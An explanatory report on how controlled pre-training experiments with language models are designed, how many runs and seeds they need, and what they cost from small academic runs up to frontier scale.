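# Cost and feasibility of controlled pre-training studies of language models

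## What is a controlled pre-training study?

A controlled pre-training study is an experiment in which researchers train two or more language models from scratch, changing only one aspect of the training, and compare the results. They may vary the text the models learn from, the architecture (the layout of the network) or the training objective. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes such experiments as a way to isolate the effects of targeted interventions, and cites earlier work that used them to study reasoning, memorization and the deliberate poisoning of training data. Researchers use these studies to establish causes, because language models differ widely in ability and inspecting the finished models rarely shows why.

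### Pre-training and the training recipe

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A program called a tokenizer splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, which the model works on. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training. The model goes through a very large corpus and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns the pre-trained model into an assistant or a reasoner.

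Researchers track progress with the held-out loss, the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.3 to about 10%, so small differences in loss can matter a good deal.

The training recipe is everything developers choose for a run. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, gives a small but complete example. The data mixture is 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics. The architecture is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with about 1 billion parameters in 16 layers. The optimizer is AdamW, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that rises to 0.0005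 and then falls. The recipe also specifies a tokenizer and a run length of 20,000 steps of about 1.5 million tokens each, or about 30 billion in total. Settings such as the learning rate and the number of tokens per step, which developers fix before the run starts, are called hyperparameters.

A model's size and the length of its training determine how much compute the training requires. A common rule of thumb estimates this compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications.

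### Why a comparison of released models fails

Take two invented models, Alder and Birch.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2023 | 2025 |
| Parameters | 2 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Data | lightly filtered web pages | strictly filtered web pages, code and mathematics |
| Architecture | older transformer variant | newer transformer variant |
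| Benchmark score | 45% | 65% |

Birch scores 20 points higher, but a reader can't tell why from the table. By the 6ND rule, its developers used 40 times as much compute, which might account for the whole gap. The stricter filtering might account for half of it. The newer architecture might have raised the score by five points or lowered it by two. The release date matters too, because it is a proxy for two years of small improvements that neither developer wrote down, and for the chance that the benchmark's questions had meanwhile leaked onto the web and into the training data. Each of these factors is a confounder for the others, meaning that it differs along with the factor under study and could itself explain the result.

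Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) observe in *open-sci-ref-0.02* that published models "differ on nearly every axis at once". For example, EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual European model, averages 0.52 on their eleven benchmarks, while their own model with the same number of parameters averages 0.57 and was trained with about a thirteenth of the compute. The gap could come from the share of EuroLLM's training that went to languages other than English, but Nezhurina and colleagues do not draw that conclusion because the two models also differ in many other design choices.

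### What training from scratch adds

To find out what Birch's data contributed, a researcher can run Alder's recipe twice, once on Alder's data and once on Birch's. Each run is an arm of the study, and both arms have 2 billion parameters and see 1 trillion tokens, with the same architecture, tokenizer, optimizer and schedule. If the arm with Alder's data scores 45% and the arm with Birch's data scores 52%, neither model size nor architecture can explain the seven-point difference, because both are the same in the two arms. The same is true of any other factor the arms share, including those that nobody recorded. This is the main advantage over statistical adjustment, which can correct only for factors that somebody measured.

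Even in a controlled study, models can differ by chance. Every run starts from random parameter values and processes its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed, so the same recipe with a new seed gives a slightly different model. If scores typically vary by two points between seeds, a seven-point gap is probably real, but a one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Changing only one thing is also harder than it sounds. A model has a table of parameters for reading tokens in, and it may use the same table or a second one for writing them out. Hugging Face notes that switching from one shared table to two separate ones doubles the number of these parameters, so a researcher who tests this choice also makes the model bigger. Researchers usually compensate by trimming the layers until the sizes match, but that is another change. Changing the training data can cause a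 similar problem. OpenWebText, a 2019 corpus, holds only about 9 billion tokens, so a 30-billion-token run would go through it more than three times. Replacing it with a much larger corpus would also change the amount of repetition. The experimenter has to decide which quantities to equalize (parameters, tokens or compute), and the result depends on that choice.

The metric needs to be chosen with equal care. Held-out loss works well for many comparisons between architectures, but it can mislead when models use different tokenizers, which split the same text into different pieces, or different training datasets. As Hugging Face points out, training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to guess, and the model may be no more capable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this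 by scoring all its models on the same held-out text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay that compares datasets from different years, rejects loss on a fixed text and uses benchmark scores instead, although they are noisier. Both methods are defensible, but each favors the training corpus that most resembles its test material.

### The compute multiplier

An improvement of 0.1 in loss or seven points on a benchmark is hard to compare with a gain from another study, so researchers often convert gains into compute. Suppose an old recipe needs 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.8, and a new recipe needs 2 × 10²⁰. The new recipe has a compute multiplier of 2 because it reaches the same loss with half the compute. If the multiplier is the same at every scale, training with the new recipe on 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP gives the same performance as training with the old one on 8 × 10²⁰. Forecasters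 call this larger figure the effective compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the multiplier more exactly, as a function f(C) such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old recipe with compute C. This allows the multiplier to change with scale, so a multiplier quoted without its scale is incomplete. One of the most important multipliers in the paper's experiments, that of transformers over LSTMs (the networks that dominated language modeling before 2017), did change with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 3.4 (after subtracting the part of the loss that no model could remove) and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach.

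Measuring a compute multiplier takes more than two runs. Training the baseline and the variant once each at equal compute gives two losses, and converting the difference into compute requires the baseline's curve of loss against compute. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a new way of encoding each token's position in a transformer, follows the usual procedure of training the baseline at several scales, joining the points with straight lines, and reading off how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the variant. The points are a factor of ten or more apart, and the paper acknowledges that straight lines between them overestimate the multiplier. The baseline's true loss between the points is lower than the lines show, which makes the baseline look worse than it is.

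### Interaction

Alder's data and Birch's data met in Alder's architecture. With Birch's architecture the gap might have been different. When the effect of one choice depends on another choice, the two interact. The smallest design that can detect this has four arms, here with invented benchmark scores:

| | Old architecture | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Old dataset | 40 | 44 |
| New dataset | 46 | 58 |

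The new architecture adds 4 points on the old dataset and 12 on the new one. If the two changes did not interact, the model with both would score 50 instead of 58. Because the extra 8 points come from the combination, there is more than one correct way to divide the total gain of 18 points. If the data is upgraded first, the data accounts for 6 points and the architecture for 12. If the architecture is upgraded first, it accounts for 4 points and the data for 14.

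The table also shows why a study's starting point matters. A researcher who starts with the best model and removes one improvement at a time (an ablation) finds that removing the architecture improvement lowers the score by 12 points and removing the data improvement lowers it by 14. These add up to 26 points, but the total gain was only 18. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they reverted four modern components of a small transformer. They measured gains as compute multipliers, which multiply if the improvements don't interact, so a 2× and a 3× improvement together make 6×. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but they measured 1.33×. For the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer, the prediction was 21.7× and the measurement 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might well perform worse than it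 did in the Model T. The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction, because the four-component gain was 2.7×, much nearer the prediction, when they read it from individual training curves instead of fitted ones.

Data and architecture may interact less than components of one architecture do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports results for seven model recipes, each trained on seven datasets. Separate, additive effects of recipe and dataset explain 88% of the variance in scores. However, a large interaction can remain even when additive effects explain most of the variance. In the invented table above, they explain 91%, yet the architecture's benefit triples from one dataset to the other. The paper's grid also had only one seed per cell, so the remaining 12% of its variance mixes interaction with noise.

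### Fixed-recipe and retuned comparisons

Hyperparameters interact with nearly everything, and for that reason a study of "the effect of the dataset" can mean either of two things. In a fixed-recipe comparison the researcher swaps the dataset and leaves every other setting alone. In a retuned comparison the researcher swaps the dataset and then searches for the best settings for each arm. If L(D, λ) is the held-out loss after training on dataset D with hyperparameters λ, the two comparisons of datasets A and B are

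fixed-recipe: L(A, λ₀) − L(B, λ₀)

retuned: min L(A, λ) − min L(B, λ), where each minimum runs over λ

and these can differ in sign. Say that A reaches its lowest loss, 3.00, at a learning rate of 0.0003, and B its lowest, 2.97, at 0.0006. A study that runs both at 0.0003 might find B at 3.04 and pick A. B is the better dataset for anyone prepared to tune.

Wang and colleagues produced such a reversal with real data. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a widely used web corpus, and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, at two similar, commonly used learning rates. The original did better on held-out loss and on the average of five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the slightly higher rate. They repeated the runs with three seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They explain the reversal by analyzing a single, simplified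 training step. One part of the step's effect on held-out loss is proportional to the learning rate and depends on how well the training text moves the parameters in a direction that lowers that loss. Another part is proportional to the square of the learning rate and depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. If one dataset is better on the first part but worse on the second, which dataset gives the lower loss depends on the learning rate.

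Some comparisons are unfair if every arm uses the same recipe. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, calls the learning rate a "nuisance" hyperparameter, meaning that researchers must optimize it separately for each arm before comparing them. Good learning rates for two different optimizers typically differ by orders of magnitude, so a shared value would make one of them perform poorly. According to the guide, every setting that stays fixed adds a caveat to the conclusion.

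Retuning requires extra runs and can introduce a new confounder if the researcher tunes one arm less thoroughly than another. This risk grows with the number of settings tuned. Partly for this reason, Nezhurina and colleagues keep one recipe for all their datasets, and they claim to measure a dataset's effect only under that recipe. Many studies retune only some settings. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, tried at least three learning rates for each ablation and left most other settings unchanged.

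The right comparison depends on the use. The fixed-recipe effect is the one needed to predict what a new corpus would do in an existing pipeline without further tuning. The retuned effect is usually more relevant to why some released models are more capable than others, because developers tune their large runs to their chosen data and architecture.

### Why forecasters want the answer

Projections of AI progress depend on how much of the past improvement came from more compute, from better algorithms and from better data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains why this split matters in its newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If better algorithms and data steadily cut the compute needed for a given ability, very capable systems could arrive sooner than hardware trends suggest, and competitors could catch up soon after a breakthrough. The split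 also affects whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Such a cycle could run on software alone if new ideas help at any scale, but would stall without more chips if they help only in ever larger training runs. Estimates of the split still conflict, with some analysts crediting mainly data and others a few architectural changes whose benefit grows with scale. When an algorithm's benefit grows with scale, part of the past gain came from the combination of algorithm and compute, and a forecast that attributes all of it to better algorithms will be wrong if compute stops growing.

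## What does one study cost?

A controlled study costs roughly the price of one training run times the number of runs in the comparison. A run can cost $16 or $800 million, and a comparison can take two runs or several hundred.

### The price of one run

The calculation starts from the 6ND rule, which estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones. For Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developers' own estimate, in *Apertus* (2025),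 is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% higher.

Developers do this arithmetic on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once, and often rent them by the hour. Dividing the compute by the number of operations a GPU performs in an hour gives the GPU-hours, and multiplying by the hourly price gives the cost:

cost = C / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula to estimate what two AI companies spent on their final training runs. They take the peak speed to be 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the peak of Nvidia's H800 chip with 16-bit numbers. The H100, which many open projects use, has the same peak. Denain and Wu assume that utilization, the share of the peak that goes into the model's arithmetic, is 15–35%. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of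 their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. They assume a price of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour.

Hugging Face's standard test run trains a model with 1.24 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. This requires 6 × 1.24 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10⁹, or about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 35% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run should take 270 GPU-hours and cost $540 at $2 an hour. Hugging Face reports that it takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, which is close to 300 GPU-hours and implies a utilization of about 32%.

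The same calculation at other scales, again at $2 an hour, gives the following costs.

| Compute (FLOP) | Example model | GPU-hours at 35% | Cost at 35% | Cost at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 290 million parameters, 5.8 billion tokens | 8 | $16 | $37 |
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion parameters, 58 billion tokens | 800 | $1,600 | $3,700 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion parameters, 580 billion tokens | 80,000 | $160,000 | $370,000 |
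| 10²⁵ | 290 billion parameters, 5.8 trillion tokens | 8 million | $16 million | $37 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion parameters, 41 trillion tokens | 400 million | $800 million | $1.9 billion |

The example models have 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Many developers train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters but trained on 11 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as training a 40-billion-parameter model at the 20-to-1 ratio.

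Lowering utilization from 35% to 15% multiplies every cost by 2.3. If the price varies too, a 10¹⁹ FLOP run costs between $12 and $56. The low end of the utilization range may be the safer assumption for research studies. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. For example, *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used 23,000 GPU-hours to train 20 models, each with about 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. By the formula, its utilization was below 20%.

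Cheaper equipment can bring costs below those in the table. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards for about $4,400. This is a quarter of the formula's estimate and within the $5,090 budget stated in the paper's title.

### How the runs multiply

The number of runs is a product:

runs = arms × scales × seeds × tuning trials

The grid of seven recipes and seven datasets in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* has 49 combinations, so running each with three seeds would take 147 runs. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, they would cost about $2,400 in total, which is within reach of a student project. The total rises to about $240,000 at 10²¹ FLOP per run, $24 million at 10²³, and $2.4 billion at 10²⁵. These figures assume that every run uses settings chosen in advance. Trying three learning rates for each run would triple the cost.

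Some of these factors increase the number of runs more than the cost. For example, if a study repeats its grid with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute, the number of runs triples but the cost rises by only 11%. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) could afford to train 1,050 models for *DataDecide* (25 datasets, 14 sizes and 3 seeds) because most were far smaller than the largest.

Researchers don't need to run every tuning trial with every seed. They can try five learning rates with one seed and then run the best one with three new seeds, which makes 8 runs per arm instead of 15. The new seeds matter because the best learning rate may have won partly by luck, in which case its score from the search would overstate its performance. The number of trials an arm needs depends on how sensitive its results are to the settings.

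### What fractional designs save

Testing every combination of seven possible changes to a recipe would take 2⁷ = 128 models. Hugging Face recommends changing one thing at a time, which takes only eight models, a baseline and one for each change. Each effect is then estimated by comparing two single runs, so chance differences between them can easily be larger than the effect.

A fractional factorial design also takes eight runs but estimates each effect more precisely. It combines several changes in the same run, so that each change is present in four runs and absent from four, with every other change split evenly between the two groups. Each effect is then the difference between the two groups' averages, which has a quarter of the variance of the difference between two single runs. Testing one change at a time would take 32 runs to reach the same precision.

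This method requires assuming that the changes don't interact. The smallest example tests three changes in four runs. It reuses the invented scores from the earlier table of architectures and datasets and adds a new optimizer that has no effect.

| Run | Architecture | Dataset | Optimizer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | new | 40 |
| 2 | new | old | old | 44 |
| 3 | old | new | old | 46 |
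| 4 | new | new | new | 58 |

The two runs with the new optimizer average 49 and the two with the old one average 45, so the analysis shows a 4-point gain from an optimizer that has no effect. In these four runs, the optimizer is new exactly when the architecture and the dataset are both old or both new, so its effect can't be separated from the interaction between them. Running all eight combinations would expose the mistake. Running a larger fraction of the possible combinations gives partial protection. With seven changes, 16 runs are enough to separate each change's own effect from interactions between pairs, but not to tell those interactions apart.

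The same trade-off applies to the grid of recipes and datasets. If their effects add, training one recipe on all seven datasets and using one dataset with all seven recipes is enough to determine the whole grid, which takes 13 combinations instead of 49. With three seeds at 10²⁵ FLOP, the bill falls from $2.4 billion to about $630 million, but the study can no longer test whether the effects add.

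Studies that vary one architectural choice at a time can miss how choices interact. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to see which architectural choices affect how well a model handles long documents. They kept the data, its order, the tokenizer and the learning rate the same. One choice was the sliding window, which limits most layers to the previous 4,096 tokens. Another was grouped-query attention, which saves memory by making parts of the model share stored information about earlier tokens. Sliding windows lowered scores on a long-document benchmark by 1.1 points without grouped queries, but by 9 points on average with them. A one-at-a-time study that started from a model without grouped queries would have made sliding windows look nearly harmless.

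Bertsch and colleagues predicted a model's score better by counting how many of four harmful features it had than by adding up a separate effect for each feature. Released model families had used all four features, and most of the features did little damage alone. Hugging Face advises combining the successful changes at the end and testing the result. This catches successful changes that interfere with each other, but it misses changes that help only in combination, because those fail their individual tests.

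### How chance sets the number of seeds

Suppose that each of two arms has n runs, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. The average of an arm has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a gap where none exists and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real gap of size Δ. Meeting both conditions requires the gap to be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second). Solving Δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n) for n gives

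n ≈ 16σ²/Δ² runs per arm

For a gap of 1 point and a spread (σ) of 0.5 points, the formula gives 4 runs per arm, or 8 in all. If σ is 1 point, it gives 16 per arm, or 32 in all. At 10²¹ FLOP per run, the two studies cost $13,000 and $51,000, and at 10²³ they cost $1.3 million and $5.1 million. Very small studies need one or two more runs per arm than the formula gives, because σ also has to be estimated from the same few runs.

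The formula also gives the smallest gap that a study can reliably detect. This is four times the spread with one run per arm and 2.3 times the spread with three. With three runs per arm, a common choice, the smallest detectable gap is about 1.2 points if the spread is 0.5 points and 2.3 points if the spread is 1 point.

Grids can detect smaller differences than this suggests, because each run is used in several comparisons. In the grid of 147 runs, each dataset appears in 21, so an average difference of 1 point between two datasets would be detectable even with a spread of 1 point. Comparing two datasets under a single recipe still uses only three runs per dataset.

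Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. In a two-by-two study with m runs in each cell, the main effect of the architecture is the difference between two averages of 2m runs, so its variance is σ²/m. The interaction is the architecture's effect on the new dataset minus its effect on the old one. It combines four averages of m runs, so its variance is 4σ²/m. With a spread of 1 point, a 1-point main effect takes 32 runs in all and a 1-point interaction takes 128. At 10²³ FLOP per run, the 32 runs cost $5.1 million and the 128 runs cost $21 million. An interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many runs to detect. Large interactions take few runs if the researcher already knows the spread. For example, the 8-point interaction in the invented table is four times its standard error with a single run per cell.

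### How much do seeds matter in practice?

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measured how much scores varied between 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds. It proposed that a new dataset should improve on the old one's scores by more than this variation. Later measurements of the variation range from a tenth of a point to several points, depending mostly on what the researchers scored.

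Held-out loss varies less between runs than other measures. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), its standard deviation across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model was 0.008. At that spread, two runs per arm are enough to detect a gap of 0.03. The standard deviation was almost the same when only the starting parameters or only the data order varied, so fixing one of them removes little of the noise. The models trained on only 200 million tokens, and the spread may differ in longer runs.

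Averages over many benchmarks are also fairly stable, because the errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel out. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. On a single test of grammar, the same three models' scores differed by up to 1.6 points.

Other single benchmarks are noisier. For models with 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points on most of their tasks with some datasets. At a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point gap would take 64 runs per arm. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports accuracy swings of 2–4% for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size in academic work, and warns that gains of 2% at this scale are often due to chance. Allen-Zhu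 therefore compared architectures mainly on artificial tasks, which each test one skill and give much less noisy results.

Larger models' scores can also be noisy. The 26 models of Bertsch and colleagues include four pairs that differ only in their starting parameters, and the scores within these pairs differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points on the long-document benchmark. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and a standard error of about 3.5 for the difference between two single runs. The 1.1-point drop from sliding windows without grouped queries could therefore be zero or several points. The 9-point drop is harder to attribute to chance because it averages several comparisons. In one pair without grouped queries, the model with sliding windows also scored 7.9 points lower. Both models had two of the other harmful features, which fits the finding that the number of such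 features matters more than which ones.

Most studies don't repeat their training runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used single runs because of the cost, and estimated the variation by repeating only the last tenth of one run three times with different data. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for the average score and up to 0.9 for individual benchmarks. These are probably underestimates, because the three models shared the first 90% of their training.

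Other studies measure seed variation only in small models, which cost less to train. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages. It used five seeds per arm for its smallest model, which has 400 million parameters. The scores averaged 0.154 and 0.142, with a standard deviation of just under 0.004 in each arm, and every run in the better arm scored higher than every run in the other. By the formula, two runs per arm would have been enough. The result is weaker evidence about the paper's larger models, for which the gap and the spread may both be different.

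### Ways to need fewer runs

The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the spread in their results, so halving the spread saves as much as cutting the price of computing to a quarter.

One way to do this is to give both arms the same seed, so that good or bad luck affects both and partly cancels in the difference. In the study of synthetic pre-pretraining, the second arm trained first on artificial sequences of brackets. In three same-seed pairs, it scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points higher than the first arm. These differences vary far less than those between unrelated runs would. At face value, pairing cuts the number of runs needed about ninefold, but three pairs are too few to trust that figure. Even with pairing, the gain on the grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Pairing also works only partly when comparing architectures, because a new component has parameters that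 the baseline lacks. Bertsch and colleagues reused the same starting values where they could and drew new ones for the rest.

Stopping repeat runs early also saves compute. Magnusson and colleagues completed all three seeds for their largest models, but stopped the second and third seeds of the smaller ones after a quarter of the training.

Heineman and colleagues found that researchers can identify noisy benchmarks from a single training run, without training extra models. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders, and compared the variation between runs with the variation between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during a run. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the last few checkpoints also tended to vary more across starting parameters (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86).

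They then defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a set of comparable models, and its noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last checkpoints of a run. They divided both by the average score. To test three remedies, they measured how often small models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as larger models did.

- Some benchmarks consist of many subtasks, and dropping the noisy ones helps. Sixteen subtasks of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with 57 subjects, had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and improved the agreement by 2.6 percentage points.
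- Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, instead of using only the final one, raised the agreement on a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%.
- Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, helped most. It raised the signal-to-noise ratio of the 30-benchmark average from 10.0 to 31.5 and the agreement from 77.0% to 83.7%. On a set of competition mathematics problems the agreement rose from 51% to 90%.

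If the variation between seeds shrinks as much as the variation between checkpoints, the third remedy cuts the number of runs needed about tenfold. But a model can give more probability to the reference answer without solving more problems, so a study that needs to explain a difference in accuracy still has to confirm its result on accuracy. Averaging checkpoints removes only the noise within a run, so it doesn't correct for an unlucky seed, which affects every checkpoint.

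Heineman and colleagues found that the returns from adding questions to a benchmark often diminished after about 1,000 questions. Of the six benchmarks they compared for noise between checkpoints, the noisiest was a machine-written one with about 33,000 questions.

### The bills of open projects

A few open projects disclose their GPU-hours, so the formula can be checked. The table compares the GPU-hours the formula predicts at 35% utilization with those the developers reported. The Olmo 3 figures come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which describes what it took to develop that family of open models.

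| Training | Predicted GPU-hours | Reported GPU-hours | Implied utilization | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 long-document models, 7–8 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens each | 141,000 | 170,000 | 29% | $340,000 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens | 159,000 | 276,000 | 20% | $550,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 202,000 | 234,000 | 30% | $470,000 |
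| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 924,000 | 1,050,000 | 31% | $2.1 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 5.4 million | about 6 million | 32% | $12 million |

The formula's estimates are close to the reported figures over a nearly fortyfold range of compute. At 35% utilization, it somewhat underestimates GPU-hours in every case, most of all for SmolLM3, whose reported hours include some downtime. The figure for Apertus leaves out failures and other overhead. Its developers estimate that a realistic run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, which lowers utilization to 21% and raises the cost to $18 million.

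The first row is a controlled study and the others are final training runs. Bertsch and colleagues trained 26 models using less compute in total than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, because they trained each one on 150 billion tokens instead of 6 trillion. A study can therefore use models of a realistic size if it stops training early, but the researchers then have to show that the differences between models last through longer training. Bertsch and colleagues continued two of their configurations to 2 trillion tokens, and the gap between them stayed fairly consistent. Their total of 170,000 GPU-hours does not include the initial experiments, the evaluations or some additional ablations.

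Developers also disclose what they spent on experiments beyond the final training run. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, which took 115,200 GPU-hours, or 42% as many as the main run. Debugging and an unexpected problem that forced a restart took another 46,080. Including the main run, the total was 437,760 GPU-hours, or about $880,000 at $2 an hour. The average ablation took at most 1,150 GPU-hours, or $2,300. This average is plausible because Hugging Face says many ablations trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 1,400 GPU-hours by the formula.

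Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million GPU-hours in total for Olmo 3, of which 82% went to development, meaning hyperparameter searches, failed runs, data-mixture experiments and ablations. In pre-training alone, development took 2.79 million GPU-hours ($5.6 million) and the final runs took 1.28 million ($2.6 million). The imbalance was greatest for the choice of data mixtures and for a later stage of training on selected data, where development took 2.42 million GPU-hours and the final runs only 62,000. Development had taken about half of the total for an earlier set of models with a simpler process.

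Companies also spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu report that final runs accounted for an estimated 10% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest covers failed jobs, synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments, so it can't be read as the price of a controlled study. But it does show that developers already pay for experiments on a scale well beyond their final runs.

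Evaluation can add substantially to the compute a study needs. Heineman and colleagues used 94,000 GPU-hours to test 465 models on 30 benchmarks, four times what they used to train their own 20 models. Other researchers had trained most of the 465.

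## Are such studies feasible at frontier scale?

The few companies that train the largest models could run a well-replicated study at that scale, but it would take most or all of a year's research compute. No other organization can afford one, and the gap between these companies and everyone else is widening.

Even the largest open project in the last table is small compared with a commercial run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the geometric means of those two ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours, roughly thirty times what Apertus used. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $370 million. At 15–35% utilization, it would use 1.0–2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

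### Frontier compute grows faster than chips get cheaper

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold each year. It has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, as developers used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5× a year, because chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

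Costs used to grow more slowly. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). They studied 45 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, and counted electricity and wear on the hardware. Pricing the same models at cloud rental rates gave similar growth (2.6×) but costs about twice as high. Over five years, growth of 2.4× a year multiplies costs by about 80, while growth of 3.5× a year multiplies them by about 525.

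Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Starting from $370 million for GPT-4.5 in 2024, costs would pass a billion in 2025 if they grew 3.5× a year, or in 2026 at 2.4× a year. Individual companies don't follow the trend smoothly. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because of market pressure, and expected GPT-6 to exceed both. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A 100-day run using all of it at 35% utilization would perform 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost $7.2 billion at $2 per H100-hour. That is a rough ceiling for a run of that length at one existing site, and actual runs may be far smaller.

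A fixed budget buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, so a controlled study of fixed size gets about a third cheaper. But the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year, so the share of a frontier run's compute that the budget buys shrinks by a factor of 5/1.49, or about 3.4, every year. The table applies these rates to the 32-run study priced earlier at $5.1 million, and assumes a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

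| Years from start | Cost of 32 runs at 10²³ FLOP | FLOP per run for $5.1 million | FLOP in a frontier run | Study run as a share of frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.1 million | 1.0 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1/5,000 |
| 1 | $3.4 million | 1.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1/17,000 |
| 2 | $2.3 million | 2.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1/56,000 |
| 3 | $1.5 million | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 1/190,000 |

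The smaller the share in the last column, the further a researcher has to extrapolate. This matters because some effects, such as the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, change with scale.

The second column is more encouraging, because it shows that studies at the scale of older frontier models are now affordable. GPT-3, the best-known large language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, a run of that size now costs about $500,000, and 32 runs cost about $16 million.

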